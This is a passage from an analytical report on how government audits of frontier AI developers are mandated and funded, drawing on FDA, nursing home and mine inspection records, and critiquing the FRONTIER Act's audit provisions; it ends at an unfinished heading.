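# Funding and coverage of government audits of frontier AI developers

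## What a promise of audit coverage is and how it is funded

A government audit of a frontier AI developer is a structured examination of the company's safety practices, records or models against a stated standard. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general AI models, and lawmakers usually define them by training compute, revenue or spending. Public officials may conduct the audits, or private auditors may do so under government supervision. Either way, a legislature can create a coverage duty, a legal requirement to audit every covered developer, or a set share of them, within a set time.

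In the United States, that duty and the money to perform it normally come from two different laws. Congress sets the duty in a statute that may stand for decades, but decides the funding every year in a separate bill, drafted by different committees, and is not obliged to provide enough to meet the duty. It can therefore require ten audits a year and fund only six without ever voting to lower the requirement. Inspectorates for food plants and mines have long had their duties and funding set separately in this way, and much of the evidence on what happens to coverage duties comes from them.

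### Coverage as a ratio

Audit coverage is the share of developers subject to the law that an agency finishes auditing in a given period. The number it can audit depends mostly on money, and is roughly its budget divided by the cost of one audit. The number subject to the law depends on the legal definition and on how many companies grow enough to meet it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a law covers eight developers, one audit costs $2.5 million, and the agency has $20 million a year. The agency can audit all eight, so coverage is 100 percent. If Congress cuts the budget to $15 million, the agency can afford only six audits, and coverage falls to 75 percent. If the budget stays at $20 million but four more companies cross the legal threshold, the agency audits eight of twelve developers, and coverage falls to 67 percent. If both changes happen, coverage falls to 50 percent. Higher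 audit costs also reduce coverage. With the original budget and eight developers, a cost of $3.3 million per audit would limit the agency to six audits, or 75 percent coverage.

The agency with $15 million could hide its funding shortfall by spending about $1.9 million on each of the eight developers and reporting full coverage. This would reduce audit depth, meaning how much one audit examines. Depth can vary widely, so two agencies could both report 100 percent coverage after doing very different amounts of auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible.

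### From a legal duty to money an agency can spend

In the US, the process begins with an authorization. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, defines the term broadly as any statutory provision that sets out the government's authority to act. An authorization can create an agency or give an existing one a new task, such as auditing every frontier developer each year. It may also name a sum that Congress could provide later, or leave the amount open with a phrase such as "such sums as are necessary", but it does not supply the money.

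The money for audits comes from an appropriation, a law that permits an agency to commit the Treasury to payments, up to a given amount and for given purposes. Each year, the President's budget request is due in early February, twelve subcommittees in each chamber of Congress then each draft one bill, and the fiscal year starts on 1 October (Saturno and Lynch, *The Appropriations Process*, 2022). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the US government, is part of the Commerce Department. Money for audits there would have to come from the commerce, justice and science bill, where it would compete with everything else the bill funds.

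Congress often has no new appropriation ready by 1 October. It can then pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, usually at the previous year's level. For the invented agency above, whose list of developers has grown from eight to twelve, last year's $20 million means coverage of 67 percent for as long as the stopgap lasts. A programme in its first year is worse off, because it has no previous level to continue. Agencies are also likely to delay spending the money they do have. They may not normally hold back money that Congress has provided, but GAO's *The Legal Framework*, a chapter of the appropriations manual by Congress's own audit office, lists uncertainty about the final amount as a legitimate reason for slow spending, particularly under a continuing resolution. A manager who waits for the final budget before hiring auditors may therefore be acting properly.

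If Congress passes neither a regular appropriation nor a stopgap, funding lapses. Agencies may not commit money before Congress has provided it, so most activities that depend on the missing appropriation stop, which is called a shutdown. A shutdown does not extend the deadline for the year's audits unless the law makes an exception.

Saturno writes that an agency's statutory obligations continue even when it lacks the funds to meet them, and that Congress does not repeal them merely by appropriating too little. The agency can then be legally required to carry out audits that it is not allowed to pay for. Drafters can avoid this contradiction by making the duty "subject to the availability of appropriations". On its plain meaning, that phrase limits the duty to what Congress has funded, so a shortfall no longer puts the agency in breach of the law. The agency may carry out the same number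 of audits with or without the phrase, but without it, a legislator or court trying to hold the agency to account can say that it failed in its duty.

### Why an authorized sum is not money in hand

Press reports of new AI legislation often give a dollar figure that is easy to misread. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a House discussion draft of June 2026, not yet formally introduced at the time, that would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029. Even if Congress had enacted the draft, the authorization alone would not have allowed CAISI to spend any money. GAO describes an authorization of appropriations as basically a directive from Congress to itself, which Congress is free to exceed, fall short of or ignore.

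Stronger wording in an authorization does little to guarantee funding. The Airport and Airway Development Act of 1970 authorized airport grants totaling "not less than" certain sums, but later appropriation acts set lower limits. In *City of Los Angeles v. Adams* (1977), a federal appeals court held that the lower limits controlled the total, though the government still had to distribute the smaller sum according to the formula in the original Act. Similarly, if a law authorized "not less than" $20 million for AI audits, a later appropriation act could set a lower limit.

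There is also no obvious remedy in court for the missing money. GAO notes that people with a legal right to a payment can often still sue for it when Congress appropriates too little, citing a Supreme Court decision from 1886. But if an audit never took place, nobody is owed payment for it.

Congress can also fund a body that it has never authorized, because the requirement to authorize first comes mostly from House and Senate rules, which each chamber can waive. FedScoop reports that CAISI lacked a formal authorization when the draft appeared. Funding without a current authorization is common. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) tied $461 billion of the appropriations for 2022 to authorizations that had expired. So whether an AI bill authorizes a sum proves little about future funding.

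Authorizing language does constrain how an agency divides the money it gets. The Justice Department's authorization act for fiscal 1979 reserved $2 million of the immigration service's funds for cases against alleged Nazi war criminals. The appropriation was a lump sum that didn't mention those cases, but GAO concluded that the service still had to set the $2 million aside. In another case from the same decade, an authorization reserved $18 million for the UN children's fund, the later appropriation act named $15 million, and GAO held the agency to the $15 million. Reserving a sum for audits in an authorization therefore gives some protection against the agency's own managers, but a later Congress can still override it by naming a lower figure in the appropriation.

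Without such a reservation, an agency may generally shift money from one purpose to another within a single lump-sum appropriation, so a director could move funds from audits to, say, writing technical standards if the same account pays for both. Moving money between accounts, however, requires permission in law. In 1992 the United States Information Agency ran short in its salaries and expenses account and used its radio construction account to pay for a $4.6 million exhibition, which GAO found improper. A director whose audit programme is short of money may therefore be unable to use a surplus in another of the agency's accounts.

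Congress can also deliberately stop audits without repealing the duty to conduct them. Saturno observes that Congress sometimes denies an agency funds to prevent actions that the law requires, including the enforcement of rules. The prohibition is in the appropriation act, so anyone who reads only the statute that creates the coverage duty will miss it.

### Four ways to pay

Annual appropriations of tax money are only one way to fund an audit programme.

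1. With appropriated tax money, Congress sets the budget each year and the audited companies pay nothing towards it directly.
2. With fees that still need an appropriation, the companies pay, but the regulator may spend only what Congress approves, which is broadly how the Securities and Exchange Commission works.
3. With assessments outside the appropriations process, the regulator charges the companies it supervises and may spend the proceeds without a yearly vote.
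4. With a developer paying its own auditor, the money never passes through a public budget at all, and the government's part is to require the audit and perhaps to license those who perform it.

Industry pays both fees and assessments, but coverage depends on who controls the spending. An agency can collect enough from developers to audit all of them and still fall short if Congress approves only part of the sum. Federal bank supervisors do not face that limit. Unlike most federal agencies, the three main bank regulators have their own sources of income and set their own annual budgets, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault*. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is part of the Treasury but has a separate budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators*. Congress could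 in principle create the same arrangement for an AI audit office inside the Commerce Department.

When developers pay for their own audits, the audits do not depend on an appropriation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would fund yearly compliance audits this way. This creates a possible conflict of interest, since the auditor's income comes from the company under examination. Brundage and colleagues, who favour private auditing, want urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The supply of competent auditors and the government's capacity to check that the audits took place still limit coverage.

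### A handful of companies

Few companies are involved. The announcement from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the bill, quotes his colleague Scott Franklin on "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. Older inspection regimes often cover thousands of sites, so the arithmetic of coverage is different for them.

An inspectorate that visits 4,000 of its 5,000 sites in a year has 80 percent coverage, and if it chose the sites at random, it can estimate fairly well what it would have found at the other 1,000. An AI agency that audits four of five developers also has 80 percent coverage, but those audits reveal little about the fifth developer, which may have the most capable model. One more company over the threshold would add a fifth to the agency's workload, while one more site would barely change the inspectorate's. A duty to audit 20 percent of developers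 each year would also mean 1.4 audits if there were seven developers, so the law would have to specify whether to round up or down.

Having few developers to audit also has an advantage. Auditing all of them every year is at least conceivable, and a missed one is hard to hide. This makes a duty to audit each developer more natural for AI than a duty to audit a share of them. But with so few developers, a modest cut in funds can eliminate a large part of the coverage.

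### Three activities that share the name "audit"

A coverage figure means little until it is clear what the agency is counting, and people use "audit" for at least three activities.

One kind of audit checks whether a company has complied with its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it will identify and reduce severe risks. The auditor reads records, interviews staff and compares practice with the published commitments. This work suits a yearly timetable, and its natural unit is the company. Its weakness is that a company can pass by following an undemanding framework.

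Another is testing a model, for instance to find out whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack. Coverage is then counted by model, and the timing of the work depends on when models are released. If a developer releases five models in a year and the agency tests one, coverage is 100 percent by company and 20 percent by model. Brundage and colleagues argue that model tests, however rigorous, cannot replace an examination of the whole company, because harm can also come from weak security, poor decision-making or a model that the company uses only internally.

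The third activity is investigating incidents, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over one. Nobody can schedule incidents, so an annual quota for investigating them would make no sense, but these investigations still affect the quota for everything else. If the same small staff handles all three kinds of work, a serious incident in the spring may take auditors away from compliance visits planned for the summer. Coverage for the year would then fall even though Congress had not cut funding and no new developer had joined the list.

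## What earlier inspection mandates delivered on yearly appropriations

Three American inspection programs have numerical inspection requirements and funding that the government sets each year. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must inspect food facilities at fixed intervals. State agencies must inspect nursing homes for the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal body that pays them to do it. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the Labor Department, must inspect every working mine several times a year. All three programs have fallen short, but by very different amounts. MSHA's recent shortfall is around 2 percent of its inspections, while FDA has missed its target for foreign food facilities by about 95 percent. Yearly funding alone can't explain the difference, since all three programs depend on it.

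### Food facilities

The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 requires FDA to inspect each high-risk domestic facility at least once every three years and every other domestic facility at least once every five. A facility may count as high-risk because it makes a food with known dangers, such as infant formula, or because an earlier inspection found a violation. GAO's *Food Safety* (2025) compared this requirement with FDA's records for fiscal 2018 to 2023, when FDA averaged 8,353 domestic inspections a year. The law covered about 75,000 domestic facilities at the end of that period, more than 17,000 of them high-risk. Inspecting that many on schedule would take an average of roughly 17,300 inspections a year over the long run. Because each facility falls due three or five years after its last visit, the number due varies from year to year, so a better measure for any single year is the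 share of due facilities that FDA missed.

By that measure, FDA came close to meeting its mandate before the pandemic. In fiscal 2019 it missed about 7 percent of the high-risk facilities due for inspection, despite a 35-day government shutdown. That share rose to 40 percent in fiscal 2020 and 49 percent in fiscal 2021. Among other facilities due for inspection, it missed about 38 percent in fiscal 2020 and nearly 74 percent in fiscal 2021.

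Part of the second year's increase is carryover, because a facility that FDA misses stays on the list and joins those due the following year. For example, a hypothetical agency might have just enough inspectors for the 1,000 sites that fall due each year. If it loses half a year of inspections, it will start the next year with 1,500 sites due and miss a third of them, even at full staff.

FDA officials attributed the growing gaps to the shutdown and the pandemic, which made visits difficult and sometimes impossible. FDA had nearly complied with the mandate in 2018 and 2019, which supports their explanation of the sudden jump but does not explain the slow recovery. In August 2024 FDA was still working through the backlog, and its officials told GAO that a staff shortage was their main obstacle. FDA had 432 investigators for domestic and foreign inspections together, 90 percent of its staffing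 ceiling. Nearly a quarter of them were already eligible to retire, and a new recruit needs about two years of training. Outbreaks of foodborne illness also pull investigators away from routine visits. Most likely, the pandemic caused the domestic gap and the staff shortage prolonged it.

These percentages understate the gap, because FDA counts attempted inspections towards its target. In an attempted inspection, the investigator visits but cannot inspect, for example because the plant is not running that day. Attempts made up nearly a third of the domestic total, so FDA completed fewer than 6,000 inspections in an average year. Counting an attempt is reasonable if the company has gone out of business, because the visit corrects FDA's list and nothing remains to inspect. But if the plant was only closed for the day, FDA generally plans to return within a year, and until then it counts the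 plant as covered without having inspected it. By June 2026 FDA had introduced procedures for confirming that a plant is open before an investigator sets out.

For foreign inspections, FDA was far below its target even before the pandemic. The 2011 Act set annual targets that rose to 19,200 inspections in 2016, and FDA interprets the Act as keeping that target in force. FDA's best year between 2018 and 2023 was fiscal 2019, when it completed 1,727 inspections, or 9 percent of the target. The pandemic then cut the number to 64 in fiscal 2021, and the average over the six years was 917 a year.

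FDA could not have closed this gap by filling its vacancies. It expected to conduct 1,008 foreign inspections in fiscal 2024. If it had hired up to its staffing ceiling and foreign inspections had grown in proportion, the number would have been about 1,120. At FDA's estimated average of about $38,700 per foreign inspection, 19,200 inspections would cost about $743 million a year, compared with about $35 million for the 917 it averaged.

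The target was so far beyond FDA's means that it had little influence on what the agency did. In January 2015, GAO asked FDA to work out how many foreign inspections food safety required. FDA finished the analysis in May 2023 and arrived at 4,695 a year, but it did not send the result to Congress or use it in planning. It instead based its plans on how many inspections it had the capacity to do. GAO objected that Congress needed to know how many FDA should do. Congress had still not acted by February 2026. By June, FDA had set up a workgroup to determine the number again, and the legal target was still 19,200.

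### Nursing homes

State staff carry out nursing home inspections, which the sector calls surveys, under a federal deadline. Each home must have a standard survey at least every 15.9 months, and the average interval should be no more than 12.9 months, according to Provider Magazine's *CMS Releases the FY26 Mission and Priority Document*. With over 14,000 homes in the country, that average implies about 13,000 standard surveys a year.

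CMS does not expect to reach that level. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS budget proposal would shift nursing facility oversight* gives completion rates of 72 to 75 percent for fiscal 2024, depending on how the home is certified, on a budget of $412 million. For fiscal 2026, CMS asked for $442 million and projected that completion would fall to 65 percent in two of the three categories of home. Coverage would fall despite the larger request because CMS wanted to spend more on investigating complaints, which had increased, and less on standard surveys.

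The following year's request also fell short of the duty. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, reports that the President asked for $487 million for fiscal 2027, about $50 million more than Congress had provided for 2026, with the goal of completing 78 percent of mandatory surveys. That category includes complaint surveys, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 65 percent. Even if Congress granted the full request, the plan would leave more than a fifth of mandatory surveys undone. A coverage duty can therefore be underfunded before Congress votes, when the administration decides how much to request.

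Inspection delays vary greatly between states, which national averages don't show. In July 2026 about 13 percent of nursing home inspections were overdue nationally and 58 percent in Virginia, according to *Nursing home oversight officials vow stronger enforcement as complaints surge, inspections lag*, a report by the Richmond television station WTVR. In August 2026, 86 percent of homes in Alabama, 56 percent in Virginia and 21 percent in Tennessee had gone two years or more without a standard inspection, according to *Nursing Home Inspect*, a ProPublica database (Talbot, Groeger and Ornstein, 2017). Virginia's two figures are nearly the same, which suggests that most of its late homes were at least eight months past the limit.

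Iowa also had a serious backlog and has almost eliminated it. Iowa Public Radio's *Iowa now meets federal nursing home inspection requirements, audit finds* (2026) covers two reviews by the state auditor, Rob Sand. In 2024 he found that inspections were 17.1 months apart on average, and that 85.4 percent of homes had missed the 15.9-month limit at least once in their last three inspection cycles. By 2026 the average was 12 months and the share was 2.8 percent. Sand gave most of the credit to an increase in the number of inspectors. He is the Democratic candidate for governor and was praising a Republican legislature and administration for funding the increase, so his account is at least not self-serving.

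Part of Iowa's drop from 85.4 to 2.8 percent may have come from the worst years leaving the period under review. Three cycles at the old pace of 17.1 months reach back more than four years from 2024, well into the pandemic, while three cycles at 12 months reach back only to 2023. The shorter average interval is more reliable evidence of a real change.

Virginia has also been hiring, with slower results. In mid-2025, its inspection office had a vacancy rate of nearly 50 percent and 68 percent of homes were overdue for inspection, and the governor ordered the office to recruit. By July 2026 vacancies were down to 25 percent, according to WTVR's *Severe nursing home violations surge 77% in Virginia following reform efforts*, but the overdue share had fallen by only ten percentage points. The office's director, April Dovel, pointed to a large number of complaints from the public, which the same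 inspectors handle. She also conceded that other states had reduced the effect of staff shortages by changing their internal processes. Both states have the same federal deadline and receive money from the same federal agency, so the difference between them must come largely from how each handled hiring, workload and management.

In September 2026 CMS began a national change to its nursing home surveys. High-performing homes may qualify for a streamlined survey, which leaves inspectors more time for homes and complaints that present greater risks, according to a memo on the Virginia Department of Health's *Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS)* page. Completion rates may well rise as a result, but later figures will count some shorter surveys alongside full ones.

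### Mines

The Mine Act of 1977 requires MSHA to fully inspect each underground mine at least four times a year and each surface mine at least twice. These long inspections cover records, roof supports, gas, dust, ventilation and electrical equipment in all accessible areas. The best account of what happened when money ran short is a 2007 audit by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, *Underground Coal Mine Inspection Mandate Not Fulfilled Due to Resource Limitations*.

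In fiscal 2006, MSHA missed at least one required inspection at 107 of 731 underground coal mines. It missed 147 of the roughly 2,600 inspections due by the auditors' corrected count. It therefore completed every required inspection at 85 percent of mines, and about 94 percent of inspections overall. MSHA's own data implied 97 percent, mainly because the agency had counted as complete 51 inspections that one district started and then cancelled, and 22 at mines that inspectors found inactive.

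Congress raised the coal inspection appropriation by less than 1 percent between fiscal 2002 and 2006, from $116.1 million to $117.2 million. Over the same period, mandatory pay rises pushed labour costs from $78.8 million to $84.9 million. MSHA could not afford to replace people who left, and the number of coal inspectors fell from 605 to 496. The inspection duty was practically unchanged, but mining was expanding. With fewer inspectors and 9 percent more coal-cutting machinery in operation, each inspector had about a third more machinery to cover.

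MSHA also managed its existing inspectors badly. Of the 147 missed inspections, 125 were in southern West Virginia, the district with the lowest staffing in the country. It had 0.44 inspectors for each major piece of mining machinery, against an average of 0.64. But eastern Kentucky had only 0.51 and missed five inspections, and the district covering central Kentucky and its neighbours had 0.53 and missed none. The differences in workload are too small to explain such a large gap in missed inspections. Headquarters received quarterly reports on missed inspections and was supposed to send help from other districts, but it could not show that it had used the reports to do so.

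MSHA said that 2006 was an aberration. Fatal accidents at the Sago, Aracoma and Darby mines had required investigations and internal reviews, which drew many of their team members from the coal inspectorate. Aracoma was in the southern West Virginia district. Incidents would also displace scheduled audits at a small AI audit office.

MSHA began its recovery by hiring 273 enforcement staff between July 2006 and the autumn of 2007. That was more than half the number of coal inspectors it had in 2006, though some of the new staff will have replaced people who were leaving. Trainees may not inspect a coal mine alone until they complete formal training, so in October 2007 MSHA adopted a "100 Percent Plan", under which it sent experienced inspectors to understaffed districts for two weeks at a time and approved overtime and altered schedules. It also asked for 244 more staff in its fiscal 2008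 budget.

MSHA later reported completion rates of 100 percent for fiscal 2019 and 2020 and 99.71 percent for 2021. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023) disputed those rates, estimating that MSHA had not done 1,589 mandatory inspections between fiscal 2018 and 2021, at surface and underground mines of all kinds. In 982 of these cases, an inspector had found the mine idle and MSHA had treated the visit as removing the need for an inspection. Another 598 came from wrong activity codes in the database, and only nine were plain omissions.

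MSHA's leaders argued that a visit to an idle mine is an attempted inspection and can substitute for an actual one. The auditors replied that nobody had inspected the mine. The same disagreement arose over FDA's attempts, but the known share at MSHA is much smaller. The 1,589 are about 2 percent of the 78,598 mandatory inspections whose records the auditors examined for those four years. The auditors could not establish the full extent of the problem, so the real figure may be higher, but it would have to be several times higher to resemble FDA's.

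The number of inspections due also depends on how MSHA classifies each mine. The Act contains no exemptions based on a mine's operating status, so MSHA created seven statuses of its own, four of which require no inspections. Around 12,000 of the 89,000 mines in its database needed inspecting when the 2023 audit began, and most of the rest were abandoned. If MSHA wrongly lists a working mine as idle, the mine's inspections no longer count as due and coverage appears to improve.

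| Regime and period | Legal interval | Money | Inspections due | Inspections done | Stated cause of the gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic food facilities, fiscal 2018–23 | 3 years if high-risk, otherwise 5 | $28,600 per high-risk inspection, $14,900 per other inspection | About 17,300 a year over the long run | 8,353 a year, nearly a third only attempted | Shutdown, pandemic, too few investigators | GAO |
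| Foreign food facilities, fiscal 2018–23 | Fixed yearly number | $38,700 per inspection | 19,200 a year | 917 a year | Too few investigators, travel, pandemic | GAO |
| Nursing homes, fiscal 2024 | 15.9 months at most, 12.9 on average | $412 million for the survey programme | About 13,000 a year | 72–75 percent | Complaints, inspector vacancies | Becker's Hospital Review; WTVR |
| Underground coal mines, fiscal 2006 | Four a year | $117.2 million for all coal mine inspection | About 2,600 | About 94 percent | Fewer inspectors, more mining, weak management | Department of Labor Office of Inspector General |
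| All mines, fiscal 2018–21 | Four a year underground, two at the surface | No comparable figure | About 20,000 a year | About 98 percent | Idle mine visits, wrong activity codes | Department of Labor Office of Inspector General |

### Why the mine agency recovered and FDA did not

MSHA's gap was small enough to close with its existing methods. It needed about 6 percent more underground coal inspections, which a workforce can cover with overtime while recruits are in training. FDA would have needed about twenty times as many foreign inspections as it was doing, far more than overtime could provide. An AI audit office that finishes seven of its eight audits would be roughly in MSHA's position, while one with enough staff for two would be closer to FDA's.

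MSHA also had inspectors it could reassign, because four of its eleven coal districts had missed no inspections and most of the failures were in one place. FDA was short of staff across its whole programme, and its domestic and foreign inspections compete for the same people. Only 20 investigators specialised in foreign work in 2024, and domestic investigators carried out about 65 percent of the foreign inspections, so extra trips abroad would have taken staff from a domestic programme that was also behind. A single small team of AI auditors would have the same difficulty, because it would have no other district to borrow staff from.

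The timing suggests that public attention to mining deaths also mattered. MSHA's hiring drive began in the year of the three fatal accidents, and the 100 Percent Plan came two months after more deaths at the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah in August 2007. A deadly outbreak of food poisoning can seldom be traced to one missed inspection, whereas a mine disaster sometimes can. This is an inference from dates, though, and Crandall Canyon is an awkward example because MSHA had carried out every inspection due there in the two years before the accident.

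FDA's managers dismissed the foreign target because it was out of reach, so their attitude was probably more a result of the gap than a cause. Still, FDA might have done better if they had taken the target as seriously as MSHA came to take its own. MSHA may also have been lucky, because American coal production has fallen steeply since 2008, which would have made it easier to inspect the remaining coal mines with a given number of people.

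The mine record suggests that the pandemic does not fully explain FDA's failure, though it is the most obvious explanation. MSHA's inspectors also faced travel restrictions and reduced availability from March 2020. Even if all 1,589 missing mine inspections had fallen in fiscal 2020 and 2021, they would have been only about 4 percent of MSHA's inspection work in those years, while FDA missed 40 percent or more of its high-risk domestic facilities. Food plants and mines differ in many ways, and FDA also had to cross closed borders to inspect foreign plants. But MSHA kept up most of its inspections through the pandemic, so it is hard to see FDA's domestic shortfall as unavoidable.

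### How far the records support a general rule

These histories could be read as showing that legislatures promise inspections and then fail to fund them in yearly budgets. The coal budget of 2002 to 2006 is the strongest evidence for that view because each step is visible. The appropriation stayed flat while pay rose, inspectors left and were not replaced, and MSHA missed inspections. All of this happened long before the pandemic. FDA's foreign programme is also good evidence, since it reached only 9 percent of its target in its best year.

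The rest of the record is weaker, but the sample is biased towards failure because watchdogs have little reason to write about an inspectorate that does everything the law requires. GAO has listed food safety as a high-risk government activity since 2007, and the Labor Department's auditors undertook their 2023 review because of long-standing concerns about mine inspections. These cases show how a mandate can fail, but not what share of mandates do.

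A lack of money is also hard to separate from difficulty hiring. FDA had unfilled posts in 2024, and nearly half the posts in Virginia's inspection office were vacant in 2025. More money might have allowed both to offer better pay, but FDA inspectors take two years to train, so a budget increase there adds little coverage until two or three years later. AI auditors may be even harder to recruit, since the companies they audit want to hire many of the same people.

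None of the three regimes shows what it would have achieved with a different source of funds. Iowa and Virginia come closest to a controlled comparison, but they differ in staffing and management, and both depend on federal appropriations. MSHA improved greatly while remaining on a yearly budget, so yearly funding does not make a coverage duty impossible to meet. Judging whether it makes failure more likely requires a comparison with regimes that charge the industry instead. That comparison is also imperfect, because banks and nuclear plants differ from food plants and mines in many ways besides who pays for the inspectors.

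## Writing the audit duty: what AI laws and bills promise

FDA counted attempted visits as inspections, and MSHA removed mines it classed as idle from its list of inspections due. Both agencies had decided for themselves what their statutes required. A law that requires audits of AI developers can leave less room for this by specifying whom it covers, what the auditor examines, how often and how thoroughly, who does the work and who pays. If the law is vague on any of these points, a company or an agency can comply on paper while little auditing takes place.

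The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. Each very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework is good enough. The bill would not require the government to conduct any audits itself.

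Groups that want AI regulation gave the bill a qualified welcome. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing, praised its "strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases but asked for some improvements to the text. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation took a similar position in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The auditing provisions are detailed, but their wording leaves more room for evasion than Purser's praise suggests.

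### Which developers the duty covers

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates together had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Smaller frontier developers need no audit.

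Counting affiliates stops a company from escaping the duty by splitting itself up. The revenue test is harder to justify. A laboratory that raised $4 billion from investors, spent it all on a frontier model and sold nothing would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but nobody would have to audit it, however dangerous the model. The spending test already exempts small companies, since few can spend a billion dollars on AI in three years, so the revenue test mainly exempts rich laboratories with no product. These laboratories may use their best models only internally, where outsiders learn least about them.

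The bill also allows the official in charge to raise the thresholds but not to lower them. The official must review them at least every two years, and any change must take account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms usually let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. If dangerous models come to need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the law will not cover their developers, though reported coverage could still be 100 percent.

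### What the auditor examines

The value of a compliance audit depends on the developer's framework. The FRONTIER Act lists what a framework must address, including risk thresholds, model weight security and incident response. But it mostly requires a developer to describe how it handles these things, without setting a standard for handling them well. A company could set its risk thresholds so high that no model would reach them, and an auditor could truthfully report that the company had complied. To prevent this, the Commerce Department is supposed to issue regulations setting minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment.

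An IVO has to judge the framework itself, by deciding whether the developer has done enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. An IVO would have to weigh that risk against benefits such as faster medical research, with no agreed way of comparing the two. Two competent IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the developer would have a reason to hire the more optimistic one.

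Neither duty depends on how many models a developer releases, so it needs only one compliance audit a year. Its framework has to apply to all of its models and explain how outside parties help assess their risks, but the developer largely decides the amount of testing.

The IVO provisions partly make up for this. They cover models that a developer uses only internally. The IVO must file a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that a model has changed too much for an earlier favourable finding to hold. The Commerce Department may also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident. But the provisions apply only to very large developers, of which there are probably about five.

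### A yearly audit without a finishing date

The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to "retain a third party to perform an independent audit" within a year of enactment, and annually after that. Read literally, the deadline applies to hiring the auditor, and no clause sets a date for finishing the audit. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but if the audit takes two years, there is no report to publish until then. A court might well decide that the clause implies one completed audit a year, since hiring an auditor annually would otherwise be pointless, but an official trying to enforce the duty would first have to persuade the court of this.

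The first auditor may also have no record of compliance to examine. A developer's deadline for publishing its framework is the same as its deadline for hiring someone to audit compliance with it, so it could do both on the last permitted day. A tighter clause would require the developer to publish, by a fixed date each year, a finished audit report covering the previous twelve months.

An IVO must submit a report at least once every six months, but the duty to retain one has no fixed start date. The Commerce Department has 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules, but no deadline for issuing a first licence. Once it licenses an IVO that has capacity to take on a client, very large developers have a year to retain one. Even if the department met its deadline and issued a licence the same day, the first report could lawfully arrive about two years after enactment. If it never issued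 a licence, the duty would never begin, and no developer would be in breach.

Licensing a single IVO could leave some developers unable to comply, because the one-year period starts for every very large developer as soon as one licensed IVO has room for one client. If five developers needed an IVO and the only one available could serve only one of them, the other four would be unable to comply. The bill makes no exception for this, and they could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

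### How deep the audit has to be

Both kinds of auditor are entitled to access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. The developer may impose security rules on them. For a compliance audit, these can include limits on note-taking and copying, and a requirement to read material on the company's premises. Such rules are sensible when the material includes trade secrets or details of how to steal a model, but they can make an audit slow and shallow.

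The bill gives IVOs more protection against this. Restrictions on an IVO must be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the IVO must describe in its report any material limit on its access. A compliance auditor must describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed, but has no explicit duty to disclose what it could not see. Extending the IVO's disclosure duty to compliance audits would cost almost nothing.

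Neither duty specifies how much work an audit involves. Compliance auditors have to follow "generally accepted auditing approaches". In financial accounting, detailed standards give that phrase a specific meaning. Frontier AI auditing is too new to have comparable standards, so the auditor and its client would largely decide how thorough the audit is. An audit at the lower levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe might well satisfy the bill.

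The Commerce Department must set minimum requirements for IVO assessments through regulation. That is probably better than writing test procedures into a statute, where they would soon be out of date. But the depth of the assessments then depends on a government office having the staff to write good rules and revise them.

### Who performs the audit, and who reads it

The developer chooses and pays the auditor under both duties. A compliance auditor needs no licence but must have demonstrated competence. Neither the compliance auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the results. But the bill does not stop a developer from replacing its auditor after a critical report.

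An IVO has to prove its independence from the AI industry to obtain a licence. It would be largely immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, because the injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct. The main deterrent to poor work would be the risk of losing its licence, which only the Commerce Department can revoke. That deterrent would be weak if the department lacked the staff to notice poor work.

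After a compliance audit, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report. It also sends the redacted report to the Commerce Department, the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who have asked for such reports. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department would see the full version. One clause gives it access to a redacted report on request, but another requires developers to send it an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. IVOs send their reports directly to the department.

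The bill does not require any official to read the compliance audits, or the department to count how many are completed. The department must review the incident reports that developers send it and give Congress a yearly summary of them. It must also publish a register of large developers, which outsiders could compare with the published audit summaries. GAO would report each year on the number of licensed IVOs and their capacity to meet demand, which would give Congress some warning of a shortage of auditors.

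### An office created in one line

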